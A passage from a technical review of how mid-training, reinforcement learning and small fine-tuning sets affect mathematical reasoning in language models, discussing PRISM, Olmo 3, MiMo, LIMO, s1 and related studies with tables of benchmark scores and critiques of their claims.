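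### Reinforcement learning without mid-training

The team also applied reinforcement learning directly to four base models. Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B improved modestly on MATH500 and code, stayed near zero on AIME, and got worse at science. Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME as well, possibly because its pretraining included more mathematics.

For Granite-3.3, *PRISM* reports that the result fell short of the full pipeline by about 37 points in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. The second column below shows the final scores minus these differences.

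| Granite-3.3 | Base | RL alone | Mid-training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (three tests) | 9.0 | about 16 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Code (two tests) | 2.1 | about 6 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 22.6 | about 47 | 29.1 | 51.5 |

Mid-training clearly led to a much better final model in mathematics and code. But it increased the gain from reinforcement learning only in code, where the gain was about 10 points with mid-training and 4 without. In mathematics, reinforcement learning added about 7 points to the base model and 4 to the mid-trained one, and in science it added over 20 to both. The gain without mid-training came almost entirely from MATH500, since AIME 2024 stayed below 1.5%. (The project page calls the gains in code and science without mid-training "minimal", which doesn't fit a gap of only 5 points in science.)

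IBM Research says that models from the full pipeline scored 29 to 42 points higher than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Those numbers are the full pipeline's final average scores, so the advantage is smaller.

The choice of questions also put the base models at a disadvantage. The team had the mid-trained Granite-3.3 answer each candidate question 16 times, and kept only the mathematics questions it answered correctly exactly once. Base models would probably solve many of these so rarely that most of their groups of sampled answers would contain no correct answer for GRPO to reward. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on easier problems to double Llama-3.1-8B's average score without mid-training. PRISM therefore shows that reinforcement learning on these hard questions needs mid-training, but it doesn't rule out base models learning from questions better suited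 to them.

The same selection probably favoured Granite over the other mid-trained models. The team acknowledges that choosing questions separately for each model would likely have given better results, and says it used one set to keep the comparison controlled.

PRISM's results are consistent with theoretical work by Tsilivis et al. (2026). *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies a simplified model that has to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It proves that next-token training followed by reinforcement learning can teach this efficiently if long worked demonstrations are not exponentially rare in the training data. PRISM's mixtures supply such demonstrations, which its base models may have seen too rarely.

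*PRISM* also claims that reinforcement learning lets a mid-trained model solve problems it could not solve before. Its evidence is that Granite gradually learned to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 initial attempts. But 16 failures are too few to show that a problem was beyond the model. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, so *PRISM*'s result doesn't settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

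### Changing the mixture at each stage

The team added science data to mid-training, to reinforcement learning, or to both, to find out at which stage the choice of data matters more. The table shows the effect of adding science data to mid-training when reinforcement learning used only mathematics and code.

| Model | Science in mid-training | Mathematics, before RL | Mathematics, after RL | GPQA-Diamond, before RL | GPQA-Diamond, after RL |
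|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 38.0 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 36.4 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | No | 45.0 | 53.2 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Yes | 48.8 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 29.3 | 48.6 | 16.0 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 41.3 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 40.9 |

Science data in mid-training raised the final GPQA-Diamond score by 11 to 17 points. Adding science data to reinforcement learning instead changed it by less than 2 points. For Llama, science data in mid-training improved the score by only 1.5 points before reinforcement learning, but by 11 points after it.

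The comparison isn't quite even, because much more of the training happened in mid-training. Also, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone raised Granite's GPQA-Diamond score from 29.1% to 52.9%. The model evidently didn't need science questions at that stage to get better at answering them, so adding some could help only a little more.

In PRISM, mathematics scores before reinforcement learning were poor predictors of the scores after it. Mistral-7B initially scored 12 points higher with science data in its mid-training than without it, but after reinforcement learning the two versions scored the same, and Llama scored nearly 3 points lower with science data. The overall averages are still higher for the mixture with science because GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, makes up a third of them.

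PRISM also varied the length of mid-training for Granite-4 Micro on mathematics and code. The mathematics average rose from 26.3% to 40.2% after 10.5 billion tokens, but reached only 42.4% after 31.5 billion. PRISM concludes that most of the benefit comes within about 15 to 27 billion tokens. However, in OctoThinker the benefit of longer training appeared only after reinforcement learning, and PRISM doesn't report reinforcement learning results for these versions of Granite-4 Micro.

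### General abilities

Mid-training barely changed Granite-3.3's average on a standard set of six general tests, which rose from 66.2% to 66.5%. That average includes an 18-point gain on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The average of the other five fell from 68.1% to 64.9%, with losses of more than 5 points each on HellaSwag and Winogrande (everyday common sense) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). On a second, harder set, the average rose by 2.9 points, or by 1.6 without its mathematics test.

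The other models' results varied. On the first set, Llama-3.1 gained 2.5 points and Mistral-Small lost 5.5. Liu and colleagues' small models had kept more of their general ability when specialised data was mixed with web text. PRISM's mixtures also included web text, but some scores still fell.

The largest loss was on long documents. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, Granite-3.3's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1% to 6.5% because mid-training had used only short sequences. Averaging the weights, with 15% from the base model and 85% from the mid-trained one, and then training for 1,000 steps on long sequences brought the score back to 42.2%. This also raised the code average from 10.9% to 25.5%, more than reinforcement learning achieved for this model, probably because the new data contained code with longer reasoning.

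### How far the weights moved

To compare the two stages inside the models, the team measured how far each one moved the weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the relative distance is

$$\delta(W) = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} \rVert_2}{\lVert W_{\text{old}} \rVert_2},$$

the size of the change divided by the size of the original matrix. The second measure is the share of individual weights that changed by more than 1% of their own value.

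| Model | Stage | Relative distance | Weights changed by over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | 0.175 | 90.7% |
| Granite-3.3 | RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 4.1% |
| Granite-3.3 | RL alone | 0.0004 | 4.0% |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | 0.112 | 97.3% |
| Nemotron-H | RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-H | RL alone | 0.0002 | 5.8% |

Another table in the paper lists the share for Granite's mid-training as 96.5%, but the contrast is the same. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), cited in PRISM, also found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights.

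Mid-training moved the weights 370 to 580 times as far, but the training settings could account for that. Its peak learning rate was 100 times higher, and it ran for 25 times as many steps. With AdamW, the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate $\eta_i$ and much less on the strength of the gradient. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the total distance is roughly proportional to

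$$\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2 + \dots + \eta_N^2}.$$

For PRISM's two schedules, this gives a ratio of about 550, or about 2,700 if all steps pointed in the same direction. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the distances are weak evidence of what kind of learning took place.

It also makes another of PRISM's findings less surprising. The abstract states that reinforcement learning makes "identical weight changes regardless of starting point", yet succeeds only on mid-trained models. The team found only that the changes were nearly the same in size and in how they were distributed over the parts of the network. Two runs with the same settings would tend to change the weights by the same amount even if the models learned quite different things.

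The direction in which mid-training moves a model's weights can matter even when the distance is nearly the same. Granite's mid-training runs with and without science data moved the weights almost equally far (0.175 and 0.177), but the cosine similarity of the two changes was only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction. After the same reinforcement learning, the two models' scores on GPQA-Diamond differed by 17 points.

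### Internal representations and superficiality

The team also compared the models' internal activations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). They gave 200 identical texts to two versions of a model and averaged the activations in a layer over each text. If the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold these averages, with one row per text, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

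where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two versions arrange the texts in the same way relative to one another, up to rotation and overall scale.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the mid-trained models' representations. CKA similarity between the versions before and after it stayed above 0.998 in every layer, for three models and three kinds of text. Mid-training changed the representations much more, and differently in each model. On GSM8K questions, the lowest CKA was about 0.41 for Nemotron-H and 0.63 for Granite, while Llama changed most on ordinary web text.

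The last stage left both weights and representations almost unchanged, which seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but small changes can have large effects. Llama's CKA on GSM8K questions was at least 0.9996, yet reinforcement learning raised its score on the 200 MATH500 problems by 21.5 points. Averaging over a fixed text also hides small differences at single tokens, and in a long solution one different token can determine whether the model checks a step or repeats itself. Conversely, mid-training changed 97% of Nemotron-H's weights, but its score on the same MATH500 problems fell.

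PRISM's measures therefore can't establish whether reinforcement learning taught the models new mathematics or only improved their use of what they had already learned. They also don't show that the small weight changes are typical of reinforcement learning itself, because the learning rate and the number of steps changed along with the training method. A fairer comparison would run next-token training on worked solutions with the settings used for reinforcement learning, then measure both the weight changes and the scores.

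## Olmo 3, MiMo and later models: instructions, reasoning traces and rewards before post-training

PRISM added mid-training to models other teams had already released. By then, developers of general models were building a similar stage into their own training, with mathematics as one subject among several. Olmo 3 is the best documented case because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data, the checkpoints and many of the intermediate tests.

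### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, already had a mid-training stage, which concentrated on mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 7B model trained on a mixture of 50 billion tokens, 20.8% of them from a mathematical set. Mao and colleagues found that OLMo-2 became much easier to improve after 5 billion tokens of mid-training on this mixture. If the data was evenly mixed, only about 1 billion of those 5 billion tokens came from the mathematical set. Language models had written much of that set, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) names GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among them.

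*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and training on a further 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, mid-training took about a day and a half out of 56 days. The table groups the mixture's 24 sources by type.

| Type of data | Share of tokens |
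|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% |
| General questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instructions | 6.1% |

Mathematics makes up about the same share of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture as it did of OLMo 2's, though many of the reasoning traces are also mathematical. These traces are long solutions, or "thoughts", written by models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and QwQ. The traces and instructions together make up 14.4% of the mixture, and developers would once have kept both for post-training.

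Ettinger and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of each turn in post-training chat data. Pretraining text doesn't contain these tokens. When the instruction data included them, the model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0%, because the model wrote them into its answers and the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.0%. The final mixture separates turns with blank lines.

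### Testing one source at a time

Ettinger and colleagues tested datasets with little compute, using short training runs they call microanneals. They usually mixed 5 billion tokens of a dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text and trained a pretrained checkpoint on the mix while lowering the learning rate. They tested 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. The table shows the gains in points, with the two parts of TinyMATH combined.

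| Source | Origin | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino Math | OLMo 2's mathematical set | +10.4 | +38.2 |
| TinyMATH | New problems modelled on MATH's training problems | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| CraneMath | FineMath pages rewritten by Qwen3 | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| MegaMatt | MegaMath pages rewritten by Qwen3 | +8.0 | +13.0 |

These gains are relative to the checkpoint before the microanneal, so part of each may come from the falling learning rate or the web text. Some sources also closely resemble the tests. TinyMATH contains 100 variations on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and OLMo 2's developers used GSM8K to measure progress while building Dolmino Math.

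In OctoThinker, Wang and colleagues got poor results from FineMath-4plus and good ones from MegaMath pages that a language model had rewritten, but they left open why. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests of CraneMath, both sets were rewritten, and the FineMath pages did far better than the MegaMath pages. This suggests that the form of the original FineMath pages was a bigger problem than their content. But Ettinger and colleagues used different instructions for the two rewrites, and they measured scores before reinforcement learning, when Wang and colleagues had seen little difference.

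Ettinger and colleagues then added promising sources to trial mixtures of the full 100 billion tokens. They tested each resulting model directly and again after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. From the first mixture to the fifth, the average score rose by 3.4 points before fine-tuning and 2.1 points after it. From the first to the third, the gains were 1.0 and 0.1, so an improvement in the base model could almost disappear after fine-tuning.

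### What mathematics costs a general model

DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math could give most of their training to mathematics because they weren't expected to be good at everything. To see what Olmo 3 would lose by specializing in this way, Ettinger and colleagues trained on two deliberately unbalanced mixtures of 100 billion tokens.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Non-science multiple choice | Other questions |
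|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, traces and web text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Questions, instructions and web text | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Training on the mixture specialised in mathematics and code gave scores 3.5 points higher in mathematics and 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science than training on the final mixture. The final mixture was a good compromise on these tests, although this partly depends on which tests the developers chose.

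They also removed the instructions and reasoning traces from one of the trial mixtures, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The mathematics average fell from 48.7 to 43.1, and every other average fell as well. Data intended for post-training therefore helped the base model before any post-training. It is less clear whether the benefit came from the step-by-step form of the traces or simply from the extra mathematics in them.

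Ettinger and colleagues designed some of the traces around the habits that Gandhi and colleagues studied. They had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write solutions that use seven skills, including backtracking and working backwards from an answer. In a microanneal, this data raised the MATH score by about 14 points over a strong mixture of mathematics and code. The data makes up less than 1% of the final mixture.

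### Reinforcement learning from Olmo 3's base model

Most of the released Olmo 3 models were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. For a separate series called RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model. For the mathematics run, they removed problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts and used 13,300 others.

Scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 rose sharply within the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. The pass@32 score also improved, and Ettinger and colleagues interpret this as the model going beyond its initial abilities. But 32 attempts, like PRISM's 16, are too few to show this, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 52% chance of failing all 32.

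They also point out that the 7B model started and finished close to DAPO's 32B Qwen2.5 model, which had trained for about ten times as many steps. But Olmo's mid-training had included solutions by much stronger reasoning models, so this isn't a clean comparison of two reinforcement learning methods.

An experiment with two early versions of the base model is more informative about mid-training. During reinforcement learning, the version with too little reasoning data did not start giving longer answers or learn to backtrack or check its work. This fits the OctoThinker results, and the training data for this model is public.

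Ettinger and colleagues then rewarded Olmo 3's answers at random, a test that had produced large gains on Qwen2.5-Math. The model's scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark. They take this as evidence that they had removed the test questions from the training data.

The result is consistent with clean data but doesn't prove that the data is clean. Llama didn't improve with random rewards either, despite its signs of contamination, while OLMo-2 sometimes improved on newly generated problems. Training with random rewards is therefore an unreliable test for contamination, since it may miss contamination or falsely suggest it.

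The filter itself is better evidence. Ettinger and colleagues removed any mid-training document that contained passages from any part of the benchmarks they used, including the training questions. This was necessary even for AIME 2025, because one of their web crawls continued until June 2025, months after the competition. In a comparison of two full mid-training runs, the filter lowered scores on some tests, including MATH. Part of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate practice questions. On GSM8K, the model did slightly better without the leaked questions, possibly because those questions were in a different format from the test.

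### Other general models

Ettinger and colleagues also ran their tests on several other open models. The table compares each model at the end of its main pretraining phase with the same model after later stages. Marin is an open project that began at Stanford, and Apertus is a Swiss model.

| Model | Later training (tokens) | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
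| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15T | 12.7 | 41.7 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.1T | 23.5 | 59.8 | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.2T | 48.4 | 69.7 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Marin 32B | 1.1T | 25.8 | 49.3 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 3T | 34.2 | 40.6 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 2.7T | 46.1 | 72.8 | 35.4 | 38.3 |

All six models improved in mathematics, but the gains depended little on the number of tokens. Apertus gained 6.4 points from 3 trillion tokens, while the smaller Olmo 3 gained 36.3 from 100 billion. The data used in the later stages probably explains most of the difference, though the models also differ in size and in how much mathematics they were trained on earlier.

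Models can lose part of the gain from mid-training in a later training stage. In Olmo 3's long-document stage, the mathematics average fell from 59.8 to 54.4 for the 7B model and from 69.7 to 61.4 for the 32B model, even though two thirds of the data came from the mid-training mixture.

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, from 2025, used a much larger share of mathematics and code than Olmo 3. Its technical report describes training on about 25 trillion tokens in three stages, all of which Xiaomi calls pretraining. In the second stage, Xiaomi raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the mixture, compared with 39% in Olmo 3's mid-training, or 47% if every reasoning trace is counted. In the third, it added about 10% synthetic responses to mathematics, code and creative-writing requests. Xiaomi released the models but not the training text, so outsiders can't repeat Olmo's tests on MiMo's data.

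Olmo's data is public, so other teams can use it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training three versions of a 16-billion-parameter model, one on Olmo 3's mid-training mixture and two on variants with more data from certain science and reasoning sources. Averaging the weights of all three gave a better model than any one of them. Ettinger and colleagues had seen the same effect with the 32B Olmo 3. Two runs on the same mixture scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 69.7.

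*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov et al., October 2026) reports a mid-training stage that consists entirely of prompts and responses, with the loss computed only on the responses. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same block of layers several times. Pretraining used 210 billion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion. GSM8K accuracy rose from 35.3% to 83.3%, although the prompt format also changed. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same loss, but at a far smaller scale.

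Their tests of reinforcement learning were less encouraging for mid-training. Reinforcement learning added 12 points on GSM8K to the pretrained checkpoint, which initially succeeded in about 30% of its training attempts. It left the MATH score unchanged for a mid-trained checkpoint from an earlier run, which already succeeded in about three quarters of its attempts. The benchmarks and checkpoints differ, so this is only a hint that the mid-trained model had less left to learn from those problems.

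OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about mid-training. They describe their training data in general terms, without the token counts and data shares needed to compare it with Olmo 3's.

### Solutions written by the model itself

Most of the synthetic text in these mixtures came from a different, often stronger model. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether training a model on data it had generated itself could prepare it for reinforcement learning. The paper used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so its "mid-training" came later than usual.

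They took about 7,100 training questions from GSM8K and a list of problem-solving methods from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. For each question and method, Llama wrote 128 solutions with the help of a few examples. A program discarded the wrong answers, and a separate reward model chose the solution that best followed the method. Training then minimised the ordinary next-token loss, averaged over the different solutions to each question, without using a reward.

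They then applied GRPO. The main baseline was GRPO on the original Llama model without the extra stage. The table shows pass@64, with ranges for models trained on 16 and 64 solutions per question.

| Training | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 46.3% |
| GRPO only | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| Own solutions only | 17.5–18.7% | 47.7–48.2% |
| Own solutions, then GRPO | 23.3% | 47.6–48.1% |

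The rise from 16.9% to 23.3% on AIME 2025 amounts to about two questions out of 30, so the averages are more reliable. GRPO alone lowered pass@64 by 2.1 points, as Yue and colleagues would expect. After training on varied solutions, GRPO changed it by only half a point in either direction. The main benefit at large $k$ was therefore that reinforcement learning no longer reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

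RRV and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the updates. Suppose the model gives its preferred next token a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. An update with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$ changes that probability by about $\eta A \varepsilon^2$. If the model instead divides its probability equally among $N$ tokens, each the start of a different approach, the change is about

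$$\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the confident model's probability changes by $0.0004\,\eta A$. With four equally likely tokens, the change is $0.19\,\eta A$, nearly 500 times as large. Training can therefore still shift a model among several approaches it has learned, but it hardly changes a model that has settled on one. The formula would be the same even if all four tokens led to bad approaches.

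In another experiment, the solutions followed Pólya's methods but reached wrong answers, and the models trained on them did worse after GRPO than those without the extra stage. Gandhi and colleagues, however, had found that wrong solutions worked as well as right ones for Countdown. Perhaps Countdown depends mostly on the habit of searching, while in word problems a wrong answer more often comes with faulty reasoning that the model then imitates.

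Having more solutions per question also helped more than having more questions. With the same total number of examples, 463 questions with 16 solutions each gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than 7,408 questions with one solution each.

### Rewards on ordinary text

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used rewards in the intermediate stage, unlike RRV and colleagues, and applied them to text that has no questions or answers. They call the method "thinking mid-training" and tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B.

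First, the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b inserted short thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, at points where a reader might need an intermediate step. Llama trained on half of this text with the usual next-token loss, on the thoughts as well as the original words. For the other half, it saw the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thought $\tau$ and then a continuation $\hat{s}$. gpt-oss-120b compared this with the real continuation $s$ and gave a reward of 1 if they matched well enough in content, and 0 otherwise. Training maximised the expected reward

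$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\hat{s}, s)\big],$$

using a variant of GRPO. The reward thus comes from another model's judgement, but the original text supplies the reference for it.

Finally, every model received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond.

| Mid-training | Tokens | Before final RL | After final RL |
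|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.5B | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 10.5B | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then rewards | 11B | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The full method's final score was three times that of the model without mid-training. Inserting thoughts added 18.3 points over training on the original text, and the rewards added another 3.6. The final reinforcement learning added 12.6 points to the model trained only on text with thoughts but 4.5 to the one also trained with rewards, so some of the improvement had evidently just moved to an earlier stage.

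The experiment may overstate the method's benefit for two reasons. First, the original Llama scored only 1.2% on GSM8K, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 30.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B with worked examples in the prompt. A large part of the gain must therefore come from learning to answer questions without such examples. Second, the thoughts came from a far stronger, post-trained model, and Tan and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of tokens of ordinary worked solutions from that model. The benefit of placing thoughts inside web text therefore remains uncertain.

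The gains were much smaller on Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Training on text with thoughts lowered its average on the five tests from 59.0% to 42.9%, and training with rewards then raised it to 59.5%. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages don't match them.) A model that has already learned to reason step by step seems to gain little from this stage.

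*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) combines reinforcement learning and next-token prediction in a single objective. The model reasons before it predicts, within a length limit, and training moves from easy tokens to hard ones. The model learns from the rest of the text by next-token prediction, without reasoning. The reward probably depends on whether the prediction matches the actual text, as in Dong and colleagues' earlier *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 for each predicted token.

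Tian and colleagues report that their method improves language modelling by up to 64.91% over earlier methods, with 21% of the reasoning length. After post-training, the gain in mathematics was up to 18.76%. Both gains are best cases, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

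## Small and large fine-tuning sets for mathematics

Mid-training mixtures like Olmo 3's include worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the base model has already learned to solve such problems, the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small fine-tuning set should be enough to bring out the skill. In 2024, one team found instead that models kept improving as their fine-tuning sets grew. A few months later, two other teams got large gains in competition mathematics from 1,000 examples or fewer. The teams used very different models, tests and solutions, so these results may not conflict.

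### Accuracy as a power law

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (October 2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples. For mathematics, they used up to 7,500 GSM8K training questions, with solutions that split each problem into smaller questions. The other tasks were coding, instruction following, and questions that require combining two facts. They trained every model on its set for three epochs.

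Accuracy $P$, in per cent, closely followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a D^{1/b}.$$

The coefficient $a$ sets the height of the curve, and a larger $b$ makes it flatter, because using ten times as many examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. The table gives the fitted coefficients for GSM8K and the accuracies calculated from them.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
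|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 20.6% | 32.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 9.8% | 14.9% | 21.5% |

The trend was similar on GSM1k, a newer, private test of the same kind, so contamination is unlikely to explain it. Coding scores grew much more slowly. For Llama-3 8B, $b$ was 23.43, so ten times as many examples raised the coding score by only about a tenth.

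Solving the formula for $D$ gives $(P/a)^b$, the number of examples needed to reach a score $P$. Mistral would need about 1,500 examples to match Llama-3 8B's score after 100, and Llama-2 7B would need over 100,000. The Llama-2 figure is far outside the measured range, but the differences between the models are clearly large.

### Style errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers of Llama-3 models fine-tuned on sets of different sizes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while arithmetic and reasoning errors kept falling as the sets grew.

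Llama-3 8B's total number of mistakes in mathematics correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$) than with formatting errors (0.93). That difference is weak evidence because it rests on only four versions of the model. The steady fall in reasoning errors is stronger evidence.

But GPT-4o judged format only by whether an answer had an explanation, a separator and a final result. A model that learned to write out its steps more carefully would therefore count as reasoning better, even if it already knew the mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

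Preference scores are evidently a poor guide to mathematical skill. In one comparison, Llama-3 8B scored 46.5% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples and 14.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version on 84.4% of the questions and the GSM8K version on 0.24%.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, this criticism assumes that if a model already has the knowledge for a task, its performance should saturate easily. The curves don't saturate, but they partly support the hypothesis if it means only that a few examples can produce much of the performance, because 100 examples give Llama-3 8B more than half of the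 score it reaches with 7,500.

### LIMO and s1

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept ones that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They chose solutions, written by people and by models such as DeepSeek-R1, that explained the difficult steps well and often checked their results.

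At about the same time, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a long solution to each. They selected 1,000 well-formatted questions that covered many subjects and that two Qwen2.5 models had mostly failed to solve. Only 53.6% of the solutions in this set, s1K, were correct. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

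Both teams started from the same model. In the table, the s1 scores after fine-tuning are for answers limited to about 30,000 thinking tokens.

| Team | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts (DeepSeek-R1 solutions) | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | LIMO set | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
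| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 | s1K | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| s1 | Whole collection | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

Qwen2.5 may have memorised some of these test questions, but memorisation can't easily explain all of the improvement. LIMO raised the score on problems from the 2024 Chinese high-school league from 27.3% to 75.4%, although its training set contained no Chinese text.

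Ye and colleagues attribute most of the model's performance to pretraining. In their view, a model that already has the relevant knowledge needs only a few good examples of how to use it, plus enough room to reason when it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning activates an ability the model already has, and compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the s1 work again, calls pretraining "the true bottleneck".

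However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already gone through Qwen's own post-training, so some of the skill that LIMO and s1 brought out may have come from that training. The two experiments show that a small set can be enough when added after earlier post-training, which is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

### The same examples on other models

Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO set. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code.

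This is the best direct evidence that how well small sets work depends on the starting model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical pretraining, because the two models also differ in their post-training and in other pretraining data. Ye and colleagues also used a single set size, so we can't tell whether Qwen1.5 would have caught up if trained on 10,000 examples, or whether no number would have been enough.

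The amount of mathematics in pretraining can't be the only thing that matters. By Ye and colleagues' count, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, yet Llama-3 8B was one of the models that kept improving in the 2024 experiments. Perhaps the kind of text also matters, as in OctoThinker, or the 8B model may have been too small to learn as much from it.

Fine-tuning on a small set can even make a model worse at mathematics. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini on LIMO lowered its MATH500 score from 71.8% to 57.8%, and that using s1K instead lowered it to 47.0%.

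They then mid-trained the model on correct solutions from a pool of about 10 million, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, before fine-tuning it on a smaller, harder selection.

| Phi-4-Mini | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 71.8% |
| After LIMO | 6.7% | 57.8% |
| After s1K | 3.0% | 47.0% |
| After mid-training | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| After mid-training and fine-tuning | 43.3% | 89.3% |

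Xu and colleagues conclude that small models need to train on many solutions before other methods can help. This fits the idea that mid-training reduces the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs. But they did not fine-tune the mid-trained model on LIMO or s1K, which would have tested this idea directly.

### Would the curves flatten on a stronger base?

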